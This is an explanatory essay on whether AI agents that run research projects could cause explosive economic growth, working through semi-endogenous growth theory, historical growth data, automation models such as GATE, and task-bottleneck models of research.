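# Could AI agents that run long projects automate the research behind explosive economic growth?

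## The claim and the growth theory it rests on

Explosive economic growth is growth in world output many times faster than anything on record. World output now rises by about 3% a year, and people who write about an explosion usually mean something nearer 30%, caused by artificial intelligence (AI). The Economist's 2025 article *What if AI made the world’s economic growth explode?* says growth explodes only if AI can "substitute for labour in the hardest task of all: making technology better". The technologies it refers to are biotechnology, green energy and AI itself. The magazine placed its hopes in AI agents that could "run projects". Agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to results.

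The argument has several steps, and any of them could fail. Agents might learn to run research projects while slow laboratory work keeps research at its old pace. Research might speed up while measured output barely rises. Or output might grow explosively without any automated research, because machines had taken over production. Judging these possibilities requires some growth theory, which economists developed largely to explain why incomes in rich countries have grown so steadily.

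### Two meanings of "explosive"

Some writers define explosive growth as growth above a threshold. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a long study for the grant-making foundation then called Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) set the threshold at 30% annual growth in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Because growth compounds, the gap between that rate and the present one is larger than it looks.

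| Yearly growth | Time for output to double | Output after 25 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 10.8 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 |

At 3% annual growth, the world economy would double three times in about 70 years, compared with just under eight years at 30%.

Other writers mean that the growth rate keeps rising, whatever its level. Economists call this super-exponential growth, but "accelerating growth" is plainer. An economy that grows by 2% a year in one decade, 2.5% in the next and 3% in the one after is accelerating, though its growth is far from explosive. Growth that holds at 30% a year for a century is explosive but not accelerating.

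If each doubling of output takes two-thirds as long as the one before, and the first takes 24 years, then the second takes 16 and the third a little under 11. The endless series of doublings fits into 72 years, at which point the formula gives infinite output. No real economy gets there, because something runs short first, and Davidson lists the prediction of infinite output among the objections to models of this kind. But growth that accelerates this way passes 30% a year before the formula reaches infinity, which is why the two meanings of explosive growth so often appear together.

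Recent data show neither. Output per person in the United States, the usual stand-in for the technological frontier, has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In the most comprehensive survey of long-run growth forecasts that Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year up to 2100. The survey is weaker evidence than it might be, because the organisers showed the experts only twentieth-century growth rates and did not raise advanced AI as a possibility.

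### Why capital alone runs out of force

A standard way to write down how an economy makes things is the production function

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour and A is technology, which in growth theory means anything that lets the same labour and capital produce more. The exponent a is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, or the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. A common value is about one-third, the same share of income that *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) assigns to capital before automation.

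When a is one-third, doubling the number of machines and buildings raises output by only 26% if the workforce and technology stay the same. Doubling capital a second time costs twice as much and again adds 26%. The gains are limited because the workers are already busy with the machines they have.

A hypothetical example shows how tight this limit is. Suppose an economy has capital worth three years of output, invests a quarter of its output, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Its capital grows by about 3.3% a year, which adds about 1.1 percentage points to growth. If it invested everything and consumed nothing, capital would grow by 28% in the first year and output by a little over 9%. Growth would slow the next year because capital would have grown faster than output, so saving could not raise growth in such an economy to 30%.

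If anything, the formula overstates how easily capital can replace other inputs. It sets the measure of this, the elasticity of substitution, at exactly 1, and Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as putting today's value no higher. They also find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, which is a different route to explosive growth from the one described in The Economist.

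As long as production needs people, lasting growth in output per worker has to come from better technology, A. Better technology raises output, and part of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output again. With a = 1/3, each 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output per worker by 1.5%. Technology therefore has to improve by only 1.3% a year to produce the familiar 2% annual growth in output per worker. For output to grow by 30% a year with a constant workforce, technology would have to improve by about 20% a year.

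### The ideas equation

Technology can sustain growth in a way that capital cannot because ideas are nonrival, which means that one person's use of an idea doesn't limit anyone else's. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet. A million workers need a million computers, but someone only has to write the code once. A country could therefore double its output without any new ideas by copying every factory and hiring a second workforce. If it also improved its technology, output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns, and the economist Paul Romer shared a Nobel Prize for tracing it to the nonrivalry of ideas.

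Where new technology comes from is the subject of a second equation, which Jones writes in two equivalent ways. In the more convenient one,

new technology per year = R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research effort, which in Jones's simple model is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as many discoveries, because some of them are working on the same problems. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ × A^(−β). If β is positive, the same research effort yields slower and slower growth as technology advances.

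A numerical example clarifies the role of β. Technology starts at 100, and a fixed number of researchers add 2 units in a year, so it grows by 2%. Some time later, technology has reached 200 and the number of researchers is unchanged.

- With β = 0, they now add 4 units a year and growth is still 2%.
- With β = 1, they add 2 units, as before, and growth has halved to 1%.
- With β = 3, they add half a unit, and growth is down to 0.25%.

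In the last case, with λ at 1, the economy needs eight times as many researchers to get back to 2%. That case is the realistic one for a whole economy, since Jones finds that a β of about 3 is roughly consistent with the American record.

In theories where β is zero, a constant number of researchers improves technology at a constant rate for ever. When β is positive, growth fades towards zero if the number of researchers stays constant, even though technology keeps improving, so steady growth requires research effort that keeps rising. The central result of this theory, called semi-endogenous growth theory, is that in the long run technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. With λ = 1 and β = 3, a research workforce that expands by 3% a year supports technological progress of 1% a year.

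Training researchers better does not solve the problem. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive and everybody stays in education for 20 years, the workforce is permanently better, but only by a fixed amount. By Jones's accounting, population growth explains only about a fifth of American growth since 1950. The rest came from more education, a better allocation of resources and a rising share of people in research, none of which can continue indefinitely. Eventually only population growth remains, so on this theory, with nothing else changing, rich countries should expect growth to slow. Davidson considers stagnation a highly plausible future, alongside explosive growth.

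The same equation shows how fast research effort would have to grow to produce an explosion. With λ = 1 and β = 3, research effort has to grow by about 60% a year for technology to improve by 20% a year. No human population can grow that fast. A population of AI researchers might, if firms could build more computers or improve the software to get more work out of each one. This is the strongest reason for tying explosive growth to the automation of research. The Economist quotes a well-known doubt from a 2017 working paper by Philippe Aghion of the London School of Economics and others, who compared researchers to fishermen. They said AI may solve a problem with the fishermen, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". In the equation, AI would raise R without changing β, and enough growth in R can compensate for any finite β. But the equation has no term for the possibility that there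 are no ideas left to find.

### People, ideas and food

Research effort may once have grown along with output. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modeled this with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something regardless of population size, so a larger population produces more inventions for everyone to copy. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that for most of history technology limited how many people the land could feed, so better farming increased the population without raising incomes.

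Together these make a feedback loop in which better technology creates the conditions for still better technology. More people have more ideas, the ideas produce more food, and the food supports more people. In Kremer's simple version, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, and population rises along with technology, so the growth rate of population is proportional to its own size. Growth therefore accelerates, with the rate doubling each time the population doubles.

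Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates reaching back to one million B.C., when the world held perhaps 125,000 people. Around 10,000 B.C., some 4 million people were increasing by 0.0045% a year. By 1700 there were 610 million, about 150 times as many, and they were increasing by 0.33% a year, about 74 times as fast. By 1960 there were 3 billion, increasing by 2% a year. The estimates fit the prediction only loosely, but growth did speed up as population rose. Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with each other after the last ice age, though there were only five. Those with more people in 10,000 B.C. had more advanced technology in 1500, in exactly the order the model predicts. Davidson points out that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

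World output seems to follow a similar course. In the figures Davidson uses, its growth rate first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 B.C., 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Continuing the series gives 30% growth within decades. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, did this formally in 2020. In his model, growth first exceeds 30% at a median date of 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

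Growth at the frontier has not accelerated since about 1900. From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, a change called the demographic transition. More output still made people richer but no longer led to more people, which broke the feedback loop. Roodman's model, which leaves out the transition, predicts faster growth since 1960 than the world has had. A forecast that only extends the old curve is therefore worth little, and Davidson does not rely on one.

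Davidson argues that AI could make the number of workers depend on output again, as it did when output was mostly food. If AI systems can replace human workers very effectively, both in making goods and in research, then more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas, which raise output further. Growth should then accelerate again. Davidson expects this by default if such systems arrive, and considers explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. His condition is broader than The Economist's because it requires AI to replace labour in production as well as in research.

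### How good is the history?

Using the past in this way assumes that growth accelerated for thousands of years, and the evidence for that is poor. Kremer took many of his population figures from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined the atlas and concluded that for most countries the numbers before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that they had no basis for calculating the Maghreb's population before the nineteenth century, but they printed totals for it anyway. For 35% of countries, they entered the same figure for population growth between the years 1 and 1000. Angus Maddison's widely used series on historical output draws heavily on the same atlas for the period before 1500, so it offers little independent confirmation.

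A worse problem is circularity. Guinnane shows that McEvedy and Jones preferred some estimates because the numbers fitted a smooth exponential curve, which the two men believed to be the shape of early population growth. Estimates chosen to fit a curve are not evidence of how population actually grew, which undermines the claim that growth accelerated before 1500, as it would the opposite claim.

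Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 B.C. to 400 B.C. to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined several archaeological datasets and found very little support for a long, smooth acceleration. Growth did rise in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains that at least as well as a long acceleration does. He also suspects that Kremer's model overstates how much innovation contributed to growth in earlier times. Most economists who study the very long run also stress a structural change around the Industrial Revolution. In one family of models, production stops depending on a fixed supply of land once technology has advanced far enough.

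Replies to Garfinkel's essay answered part of his criticism. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rose in strict proportion to output, as in Kremer's simple model, when any persistent rise is enough for acceleration. He estimated that since 10,000 B.C. each doubling of world output had raised the growth rate by a little under half, so each doubling took about two-thirds as long as the last. But he conceded that his model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that of 1820, so the change was probably more abrupt than a smooth curve. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that an error of a factor of two in the population of the year 1 could erase the apparent speed-up before 1500, but noted that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, the only period with tolerable data.

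I would not put much weight on the ancient part of the growth record, in either direction. A single leap around 1800 does not rule out another, but it means we can't simply infer that growth accelerates whenever nothing interrupts it. The case for an AI-driven explosion then depends on the equations and on what AI can do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back all the others as long as people still have to do them.

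## Whether growth could explode without automated research

The Economist's "only if" is stronger than growth theory supports. Trammell and Korinek separate the effects of automating production from those of automating research. If machines did all the work of production, output could keep growing quickly even without new inventions. The effect of automating research alone is less certain. With β at about 3 and humans still doing the work of production, it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

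### Machines that build machines

Extra capital normally adds less and less because the workers are already busy. A machine that can do any job removes the problem, since it brings its own labour. Such machines can build another factory and then staff it, and the hundredth factory yields as much as the tenth. Output rises in strict proportion to capital:

Y = A × K

People still add something, but their share shrinks towards zero as the machines multiply. A is now the number of machines that one machine can make in a year. If people save a share s of output and turn it into new machines, and a share d of the existing machines wears out each year, then capital and output both grow at the rate

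g = s × (Y/K) − d

As long as technology doesn't change, nothing on the right-hand side changes, so the growth rate stays constant. With s at 20% and d at 5%, the growth rate depends only on how quickly a machine produces goods worth its own price.

| Output per unit of capital (Y/K) | Time for a machine to yield its own cost | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 years | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1 year | 15% |
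| 1.75 | about 7 months | 30% |

Growth at a constant rate can therefore pass the 30% threshold without any new technology, but only if the machines are very productive. If capital were still worth three years of output after full automation, growth would be slower than it is now. With a higher saving rate, the machines could be less productive. At a saving rate of 40%, the economy would still grow by 30% a year if machines took almost 14 months to produce output worth what they cost.

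In an economy like this, saving has to come from machine income, because wages are a vanishing share of total income. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses "breakaway" for the point where saving from capital and artificial labour covers all the investment that further automation needs. Before that point, automation still depends on what people save from their wages.

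### What makes growth accelerate

Suppose that human researchers go on improving technology by 1% a year after machines have taken over production. Each machine then produces 1% more every year, so the growth rate rises. If capital grows by 15% a year at the start, its growth rate reaches 30% after about 56 years, with output growing about a percentage point faster than capital throughout. If technology improved by 5% a year, the same increase would take between 11 and 12 years, and at 20% a year it would take about three. Growth therefore accelerates only if technology keeps improving, but human researchers can make those improvements, and automating their work determines how fast growth accelerates.

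However, human researchers might not manage a steady 1%, because with β at 3 their number would have to grow by 3% a year. If their number stayed fixed, the climb from 15% to 30% would take about 145 years. Retraining people who had lost their jobs in production as researchers could speed up the climb, but only until everyone suited to research was doing it.

Technology can also improve as a by-product of production. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data accumulate and allow machines to take over more tasks, so capital comes to dominate production. With ordinary saving, output then becomes infinite in finite time. This only requires the productivity of capital to rise as some positive power of output. A power of 0.1 would be enough, which means each doubling of output would make capital about 7% more productive.

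Natural resources, however, slow growth because saving cannot create more land. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other resources earn 5% of income and machines do all the work. If technology stopped improving, growth would eventually stop too, but the slowdown would be gradual. Capital that began by growing 30% a year would still grow by about 26% a year after a tenfold increase and by 20% after a thousandfold one. If technology kept improving, growth would settle at 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with 1.5 times in an economy where capital earns a third of income and workers earn the rest. Technological progress of 1.5% a year, which human researchers might manage for a time, would therefore support 30% growth in the automated economy.

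That calculation sets the elasticity of substitution between resources and machines at 1. If resources were harder to replace, they would cap output no matter how many machines there were. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a cap is near, since humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the earth's surface.

### The price of a digital worker

Could real machines yield their own cost quickly enough? Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, made a rough estimate for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In one of their models technology is frozen, and savings buy either ordinary capital or AI systems that do the work of people. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that replaces one average American worker costs no more than

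$150,000 × s^(10/7)

To price such a system, they assumed that AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain, and used an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. Hardware with that capacity then cost about $15,000 per worker. The required saving rate under the formula is then 20%, in line with past saving rates in Western countries.

The result is sensitive to the assumed cost of an AI worker. If the brain performs ten times as many computations, the high end of the estimates Erdil and Besiroglu used, the cost rises to $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produced. The cost estimate also leaves out robot bodies. An industrial robot for spot welding cost around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be about 83%. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge both problems and do not strongly endorse the calculation.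 They reply that hardware prices halve roughly every two and a half years, so AI workers should be much cheaper by the time anyone can build them. But cheaper hardware is itself new technology, which requires research.

Erdil and Besiroglu raise another difficulty. Doubling the population may eventually double output without making anybody richer, but the output of a larger AI workforce has to go to the same number of people, who would need to consume far more per head. Some of that extra consumption would require no inventions, since bringing everyone up to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply most countries' output many times over. Even so, they expect explosive growth to be significantly harder to reach if AI cannot speed up research.

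A one-off jump in output could also push growth above 30% a year for a while. Suppose AI takes over 90% of all tasks, with practically unlimited machine labour for each, and people move into the other 10%. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one-half, output rises a hundredfold. If AI takes over only 75% of tasks and the elasticity is one-third, output rises eightfold. Growth would average more than 30% a year if the hundredfold rise happened within about 17 years, or the eightfold rise within about eight. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than their others, partly because it assumes practically unlimited machine labour, while the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

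They also checked whether the planet has enough land. Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so output could grow more than sixtyfold even if people used land no more efficiently. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They think unexpectedly difficult research is very unlikely to prevent it, because the digital-worker argument works without technological progress. This seems too confident, given how much that argument depends on the price of computing and robots.

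### Most work is not research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most of AI's economic effect will come from outside research. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They estimate that private and public research together contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. Around half came from capital deepening (more equipment for each worker), and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods.

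A 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, which they think is roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Most of the income from an AI system that could do any job would therefore come from work other than research. The resulting much larger economy could improve its technology in ways other than research, such as learning from production.

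The growth accounts probably understate research's contribution to growth. Firms kept buying equipment partly because better technology made it worthwhile. With that extra capital included, research contributed about 0.6 points, closer to a third of the total. Erdil and Barnett themselves note that if research explained all the growth in technology, its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour. Broad automation would still have a larger effect than automating research alone, but by a much smaller margin.

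Their argument is about which use of AI would add the most value. It does not show that growth is possible without new technology, which Epoch AI's essay calls essential in the long run.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy that grows through compute alone. Compute here means computing power plus the energy machines need for physical work. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and that compute grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning output cannot keep growing unless that work expands too. Once compute is plentiful, machines do all the bottleneck work, though people may keep other jobs such as hospitality or live performance.

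A person's labour is then worth the compute it saves. Human skill and compute, which used to multiply each other, now add together, so output becomes a linear function of compute. Output then grows as fast as compute, with no other technological progress. If AI also does the science, growth is multiplied by 1 + 1/β. With β at 3, compute growing by 30% a year would support output growth of 40%. Output growth of 30% would require compute to grow by 22.5% a year, rather than the 30% needed without AI science.

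On these numbers, automated science brings a modest gain but no runaway growth. This result follows from Restrepo's choice to take the growth of compute as given, which rules out a feedback loop in which better technology makes compute grow faster. He justifies the assumption with historical trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip efficiency. But Trammell and Korinek point out that a growing workforce of semiconductor researchers has sustained that trend. The model can therefore leave research out of the growth equation only because the compute growth it assumes already depends on research.

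### What drives the GATE model

Epoch AI built a larger model that connects investment in AI to the whole economy, called the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model and described in *GATE* (2025). It works as a loop:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software. Together these determine "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.
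2. More effective compute for training allows AI to do a larger share of tasks. More compute for running the finished models supplies more digital workers for each of those tasks.
3. The digital workers raise output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI.

In the model, growth is high long before AI can do every task. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can perform 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can perform about 50–70%. They then made three more cautious assumptions at once: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to do, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could perform 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

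These results help show how the model's parts interact but should not be read as forecasts. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and the recommended AI investment is $25 trillion in 2025 alone. The model leaves out the slow spread of new technology through the economy and the robots that manual work would need. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would raise growth further.

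GATE assumes no technological progress in medicine, energy or any other field outside AI, but research on chips and software is central to the model. It therefore does not prove that explosive growth needs no automated research. Chips and software each have their own version of the ideas equation, in which research spending raises efficiency and further gains get harder. Suppose the computing needed for a given result halves every year, which is within the range of estimates in the GATE paper, and the price of hardware halves every two and a half years. After five years, a dollar spent on new chips buys 128 times as much effective compute. Without research, developers would have to get all of that growth by buying more chips. In GATE, about 30% of the chip stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and the cost of expanding it rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion.

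Potlogea and Ho do not report a run with the two research sectors switched off, so their results don't show how much growth would remain, though it would probably be far less. GATE doesn't show whether people could do the research, because its equations include spending but not the number of researchers. A bigger budget therefore brings faster progress even if there is nobody left to hire. The GATE paper suggests weakening the response to spending if human researchers are scarce. It defends the simpler treatment partly by arguing that AI will do more of the research, so the model's assumptions already include some automation of research.

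### The machines still have to be invented

All of these models begin with machines that can do most human work, or assume a path to them. In 2026 no such machines exist for the physical half of the economy, which is why *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts technological progress before industrial growth. Faster research would improve robotics, and capable robots would then build more robots, power stations and chip factories until industrial growth sustained itself. The main obstacles are cost and getting robots to move as flexibly as people. People would have to help build the first generation of robots, so this growth would start slowly.

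The economist Matt Clancy doubts that capable robots will come quickly. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), he and Besiroglu debated whether AI could cause explosive growth. Clancy's best evidence was that over the past century machines took over the unloading of ships, much assembly-line work and nearly all calculation, and the displaced workers moved to other jobs, yet American growth stayed at about 2% a year. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each replaced a small slice of work and needed costly changes around them, whereas a general AI system could take over many tasks at once. Both estimated how likely growth would be to run at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade if AI could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu put the chance at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10–20%.

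Full automation could still arrive without any automated research. Trammell and Korinek show that this only requires that machines able to do all human work can be built at some cost. As long as human researchers keep raising productivity, wages rise, and eventually even an expensive robot becomes cheaper than a person. If the robot cost ten times as much as the worker it replaced, though, wages growing by 2% a year would take 116 years to catch up. Automated research would shorten the wait by making robots better and cheaper. Trammell and Korinek think this may be its most lasting effect, because even a temporary burst of discovery could bring forward the automation of everything else.

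AI could also automate research and ordinary work in either order. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to Epoch AI's essay, predicts that AI research will be automated early because AI researchers are expensive to employ, few regulations protect their jobs, and a good idea is worth having even if it comes with many bad ones. Broad automation would then follow from automated AI research. Epoch AI's essay predicts the opposite because research takes a wider range of skills than it seems to. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job. An AI system that could do the other eight, which include preparing tissue samples and running laboratory equipment, could probably do many ordinary jobs as well.

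## What it takes for AI to replace researchers

Whether AI replaces researchers depends on how much of their work it takes over. If an AI system analyses a medical scientist's data, for example, she still has to prepare the tissue samples. When AI is used as a tool, people work faster but still do or direct every task. In partial replacement, AI does some tasks from start to finish and people do the rest. In full replacement, AI does every task, including choosing the question, running the experiment and deciding whether to believe the result.

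If β is 3, research effort would have to grow by about 60% a year to produce explosive growth. The supply of people will limit that effort unless AI replaces researchers completely. If people remain essential to even a few tasks, the pace of research still depends on how many of them there are and how fast they work.

In 2026 scientists use AI mostly as a tool. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and several universities, surveyed over 600 scientists,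 who reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time into more research. If they did 40 hours' work in 33, they would get about 21% more done per hour. Research effort growing by 60% a year would grow by the same amount in five months.

### What earlier machines did for research

Machines took over parts of research long before today's AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the ideas equation) gives the example of regression analysis, the main statistical method in economics. Inverting one large matrix for a regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate. Telescopes and microscopes outperform the human eye by even larger factors. Computers transformed calculation and simulation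 in particle physics, but the economist Bronwyn Hall finds that people still do a large share of the important tasks there.

The same has happened in biology. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones include genome sequencing among the research tasks that have benefited from automation. Sequencing machines read DNA far faster than people could, but biologists still have to find out what a gene does and whether a drug can act on it. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made an equally large advance on one step of drug design, but Benjamin Jones judges that it does not, on its own, speed up the whole process very much. New instruments can also create new work for people, such as interpreting data that nobody could collect before.

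Enormous gains in individual steps of research evidently did not cause explosive growth, since the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. But better machines may have supplied part of the extra research effort that kept growth from slowing.

### The slowest tasks set the pace

Economists explain this with a model in which research consists of many tasks and needs all of them. Let r stand for the amount of work that people or machines get through on one task in a year. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the model becomes

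research output = 1 / (average of 1/r over all tasks)

This is the harmonic mean, an average that depends most on the smallest values. If half the tasks speed up without limit and the other half stay as they are, research output only doubles.

A project with 100 consecutive steps illustrates the formula. If each step takes a specialist one day, the project takes 100 days. If AI does 90 of the steps instantly, the other ten still take a day each, so the project takes ten days and research runs ten times as fast.

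That assumes the 90 specialists whose steps AI has taken over do nothing useful afterwards. If they all join the remaining steps instead, so that each step has ten people, and ten people work ten times as fast as one, then each step takes a tenth of a day and the project takes one day. Research runs 100 times as fast, because fewer steps need people and more people work on each of them.

| Share of tasks AI does at unlimited speed | Research output if people stay at their old tasks | Research output if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
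|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Several things push the real figure towards the lower column. A statistician can't take over a surgeon's part of an experiment without years of training. Ten times as many people in a laboratory also need more benches, microscopes and animal rooms, or they have to queue for the old ones. And when more people crowd onto the same few tasks, they duplicate each other's work, which λ measures in the ideas equation.

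Waiting is the hardest obstacle to get around. Cells don't grow faster when more researchers work on them. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* also cites the delays of peer review, where revisions can take years. Laboratories can run many slow experiments side by side, but this doesn't help when the result of one experiment determines what the next should be. Training and new equipment would weaken the other obstacles over a decade or two, so the gain from a given amount of automation should start near the lower figure and climb, by an amount that depends on how much of the remaining work is waiting.

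The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. At one-third, automating 90% of tasks multiplies research output by about 3 if people stay on their current tasks and 32 if they move to the tasks that aren't automated. At two-thirds, the figures are 100 and 1,000. The best evidence for a value around 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated the strength of bottlenecks separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found an elasticity below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. But they measured how different people's contributions combine, and machines may combine with people differently.

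### From automated tasks to growth

Aghion and his co-authors put this task model inside the ideas equation. They assume that automation is determined outside the model and that the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is below 1. If AI takes over some tasks and automation then stops, the level of technology rises, but its long-run growth rate does not change.

In the worked case, any explosive growth would be brief. Suppose AI takes over 90% of research tasks overnight, with β at 3, a constant number of researchers, and technology growing by 1.3% a year beforehand. In the 100-fold case, technology at first grows by 130% a year. But each advance makes the next one harder, so growth drops below 20% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, after about 17 months, and is down to 2% after 16 years. In the 10-fold case, growth starts at 13% and never reaches 20%. Compared with where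 it would otherwise have been, technology in the long run would be 4.6 times as advanced in the 100-fold case and 2.2 times as advanced in the 10-fold case.

Growth stays higher if automation never stops. In Aghion and colleagues' model, AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 5% of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 11% a year. To match research effort growing by 60% a year, AI would have to take over 21% of the remaining tasks every year. That would leave people with under a tenth of the original tasks after ten years and under a hundredth after twenty. Sustaining explosive growth through partial replacement would therefore require AI to take over nearly all research tasks within a couple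 of decades.

Aghion and his co-authors find that incomes become infinite in finite time if AI does every research task, but their proof requires β to be below 1. If β is 3, automating research alone raises long-run growth only modestly as long as people do the work of production. They also show that when the elasticity is exactly 1, growth can explode with people still doing some of the research. In one of their examples, which sets β at 0.5, growth explodes if machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, provided new ideas raise output strongly enough. With β at 3, machines would have to do more than two-thirds of production even if they did all the research.

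### How much automation a tenfold speed-up needs

Benjamin Jones asks how much progress a laboratory or company gets from a fixed research budget, leaving aside the wider economy. He assumes that wages and machine prices do not change, that people are equally good at every task, and that money moves freely to wherever it is most productive. His main examples use an elasticity of 0.5 and a budget with one-third going to machines and two-thirds to people.

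In this model, making existing machines better does little to speed up progress. If every machine used in research became infinitely productive while people kept all their present tasks, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25. AI could not improve every machine that way, because some of them are telescopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. If AI did half of the machine tasks infinitely well, progress would speed up by 44%.

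Taking over human tasks matters far more. If machines were infinitely productive, automating a quarter of human tasks would allow at most a fourfold speed-up, and automating 90% would allow up to a 225-fold one. Jones's threshold for "transformative" AI is a tenfold speed-up, which requires machines to do at least about half of what human researchers do now. If they do 80% of the human tasks, a tenfold rise in their productivity is about enough to reach that threshold.

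Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" predicted by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. If more than half of human research tasks cannot happen inside a computer, even millions of such geniuses would not make research ten times as fast.

These figures correspond to the right-hand column of the table above, since Jones assumes the whole budget shifts to the remaining human tasks. If no people were added to those tasks, the 225-fold limit would shrink to 15-fold, and a tenfold speed-up would require machines to do 85% of human tasks instead of about half. The true threshold for any field probably lies between those two shares.

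Full replacement might not speed up research much either, because the machines could be slow or expensive. Jones considers a case in which machines do half of all research tasks today for a third of the budget. If they took over the remaining tasks with the same modest advantage over people, the rate of progress would again rise only 2.25-fold. If they were barely cheaper than people at those tasks, it would not rise at all.

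Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) calibrated a model of weak links, the tasks that hold back all the others. They found, according to Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, that weak links dampen AI's effect on growth in the short to medium term. The table shows how this can happen. Automating the first half of research tasks raises research output at most fourfold, while going from 90% to 99% raises it by another factor of 100. Gradual automation can therefore have disappointing results for a long time and still eventually make research very fast.

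### Could AI remove the bottlenecks?

A sufficiently capable AI could speed up the slow tasks too. It could design robots for laboratory work, invent faster instruments and replace some experiments with simulations. It could also choose experiments better, so that scientists need fewer of them. Benjamin Jones's model largely supports this argument, because automating more tasks is how research overcomes its bottlenecks. Each halving of the share of tasks left to people doubles research output if people stay at their old tasks, and quadruples it if they can switch tasks.

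Removing a bottleneck is itself a research project. Someone has to build a laboratory robot, test it and fix its failures, and that work involves the same physical steps and waiting that the robot is supposed to shorten. Other delays depend on what is being studied. A clinical trial has to follow patients long enough for the effect to appear, and AI research needs computing power for its experiments. Choosing experiments better reduces the number needed but doesn't shorten each one.

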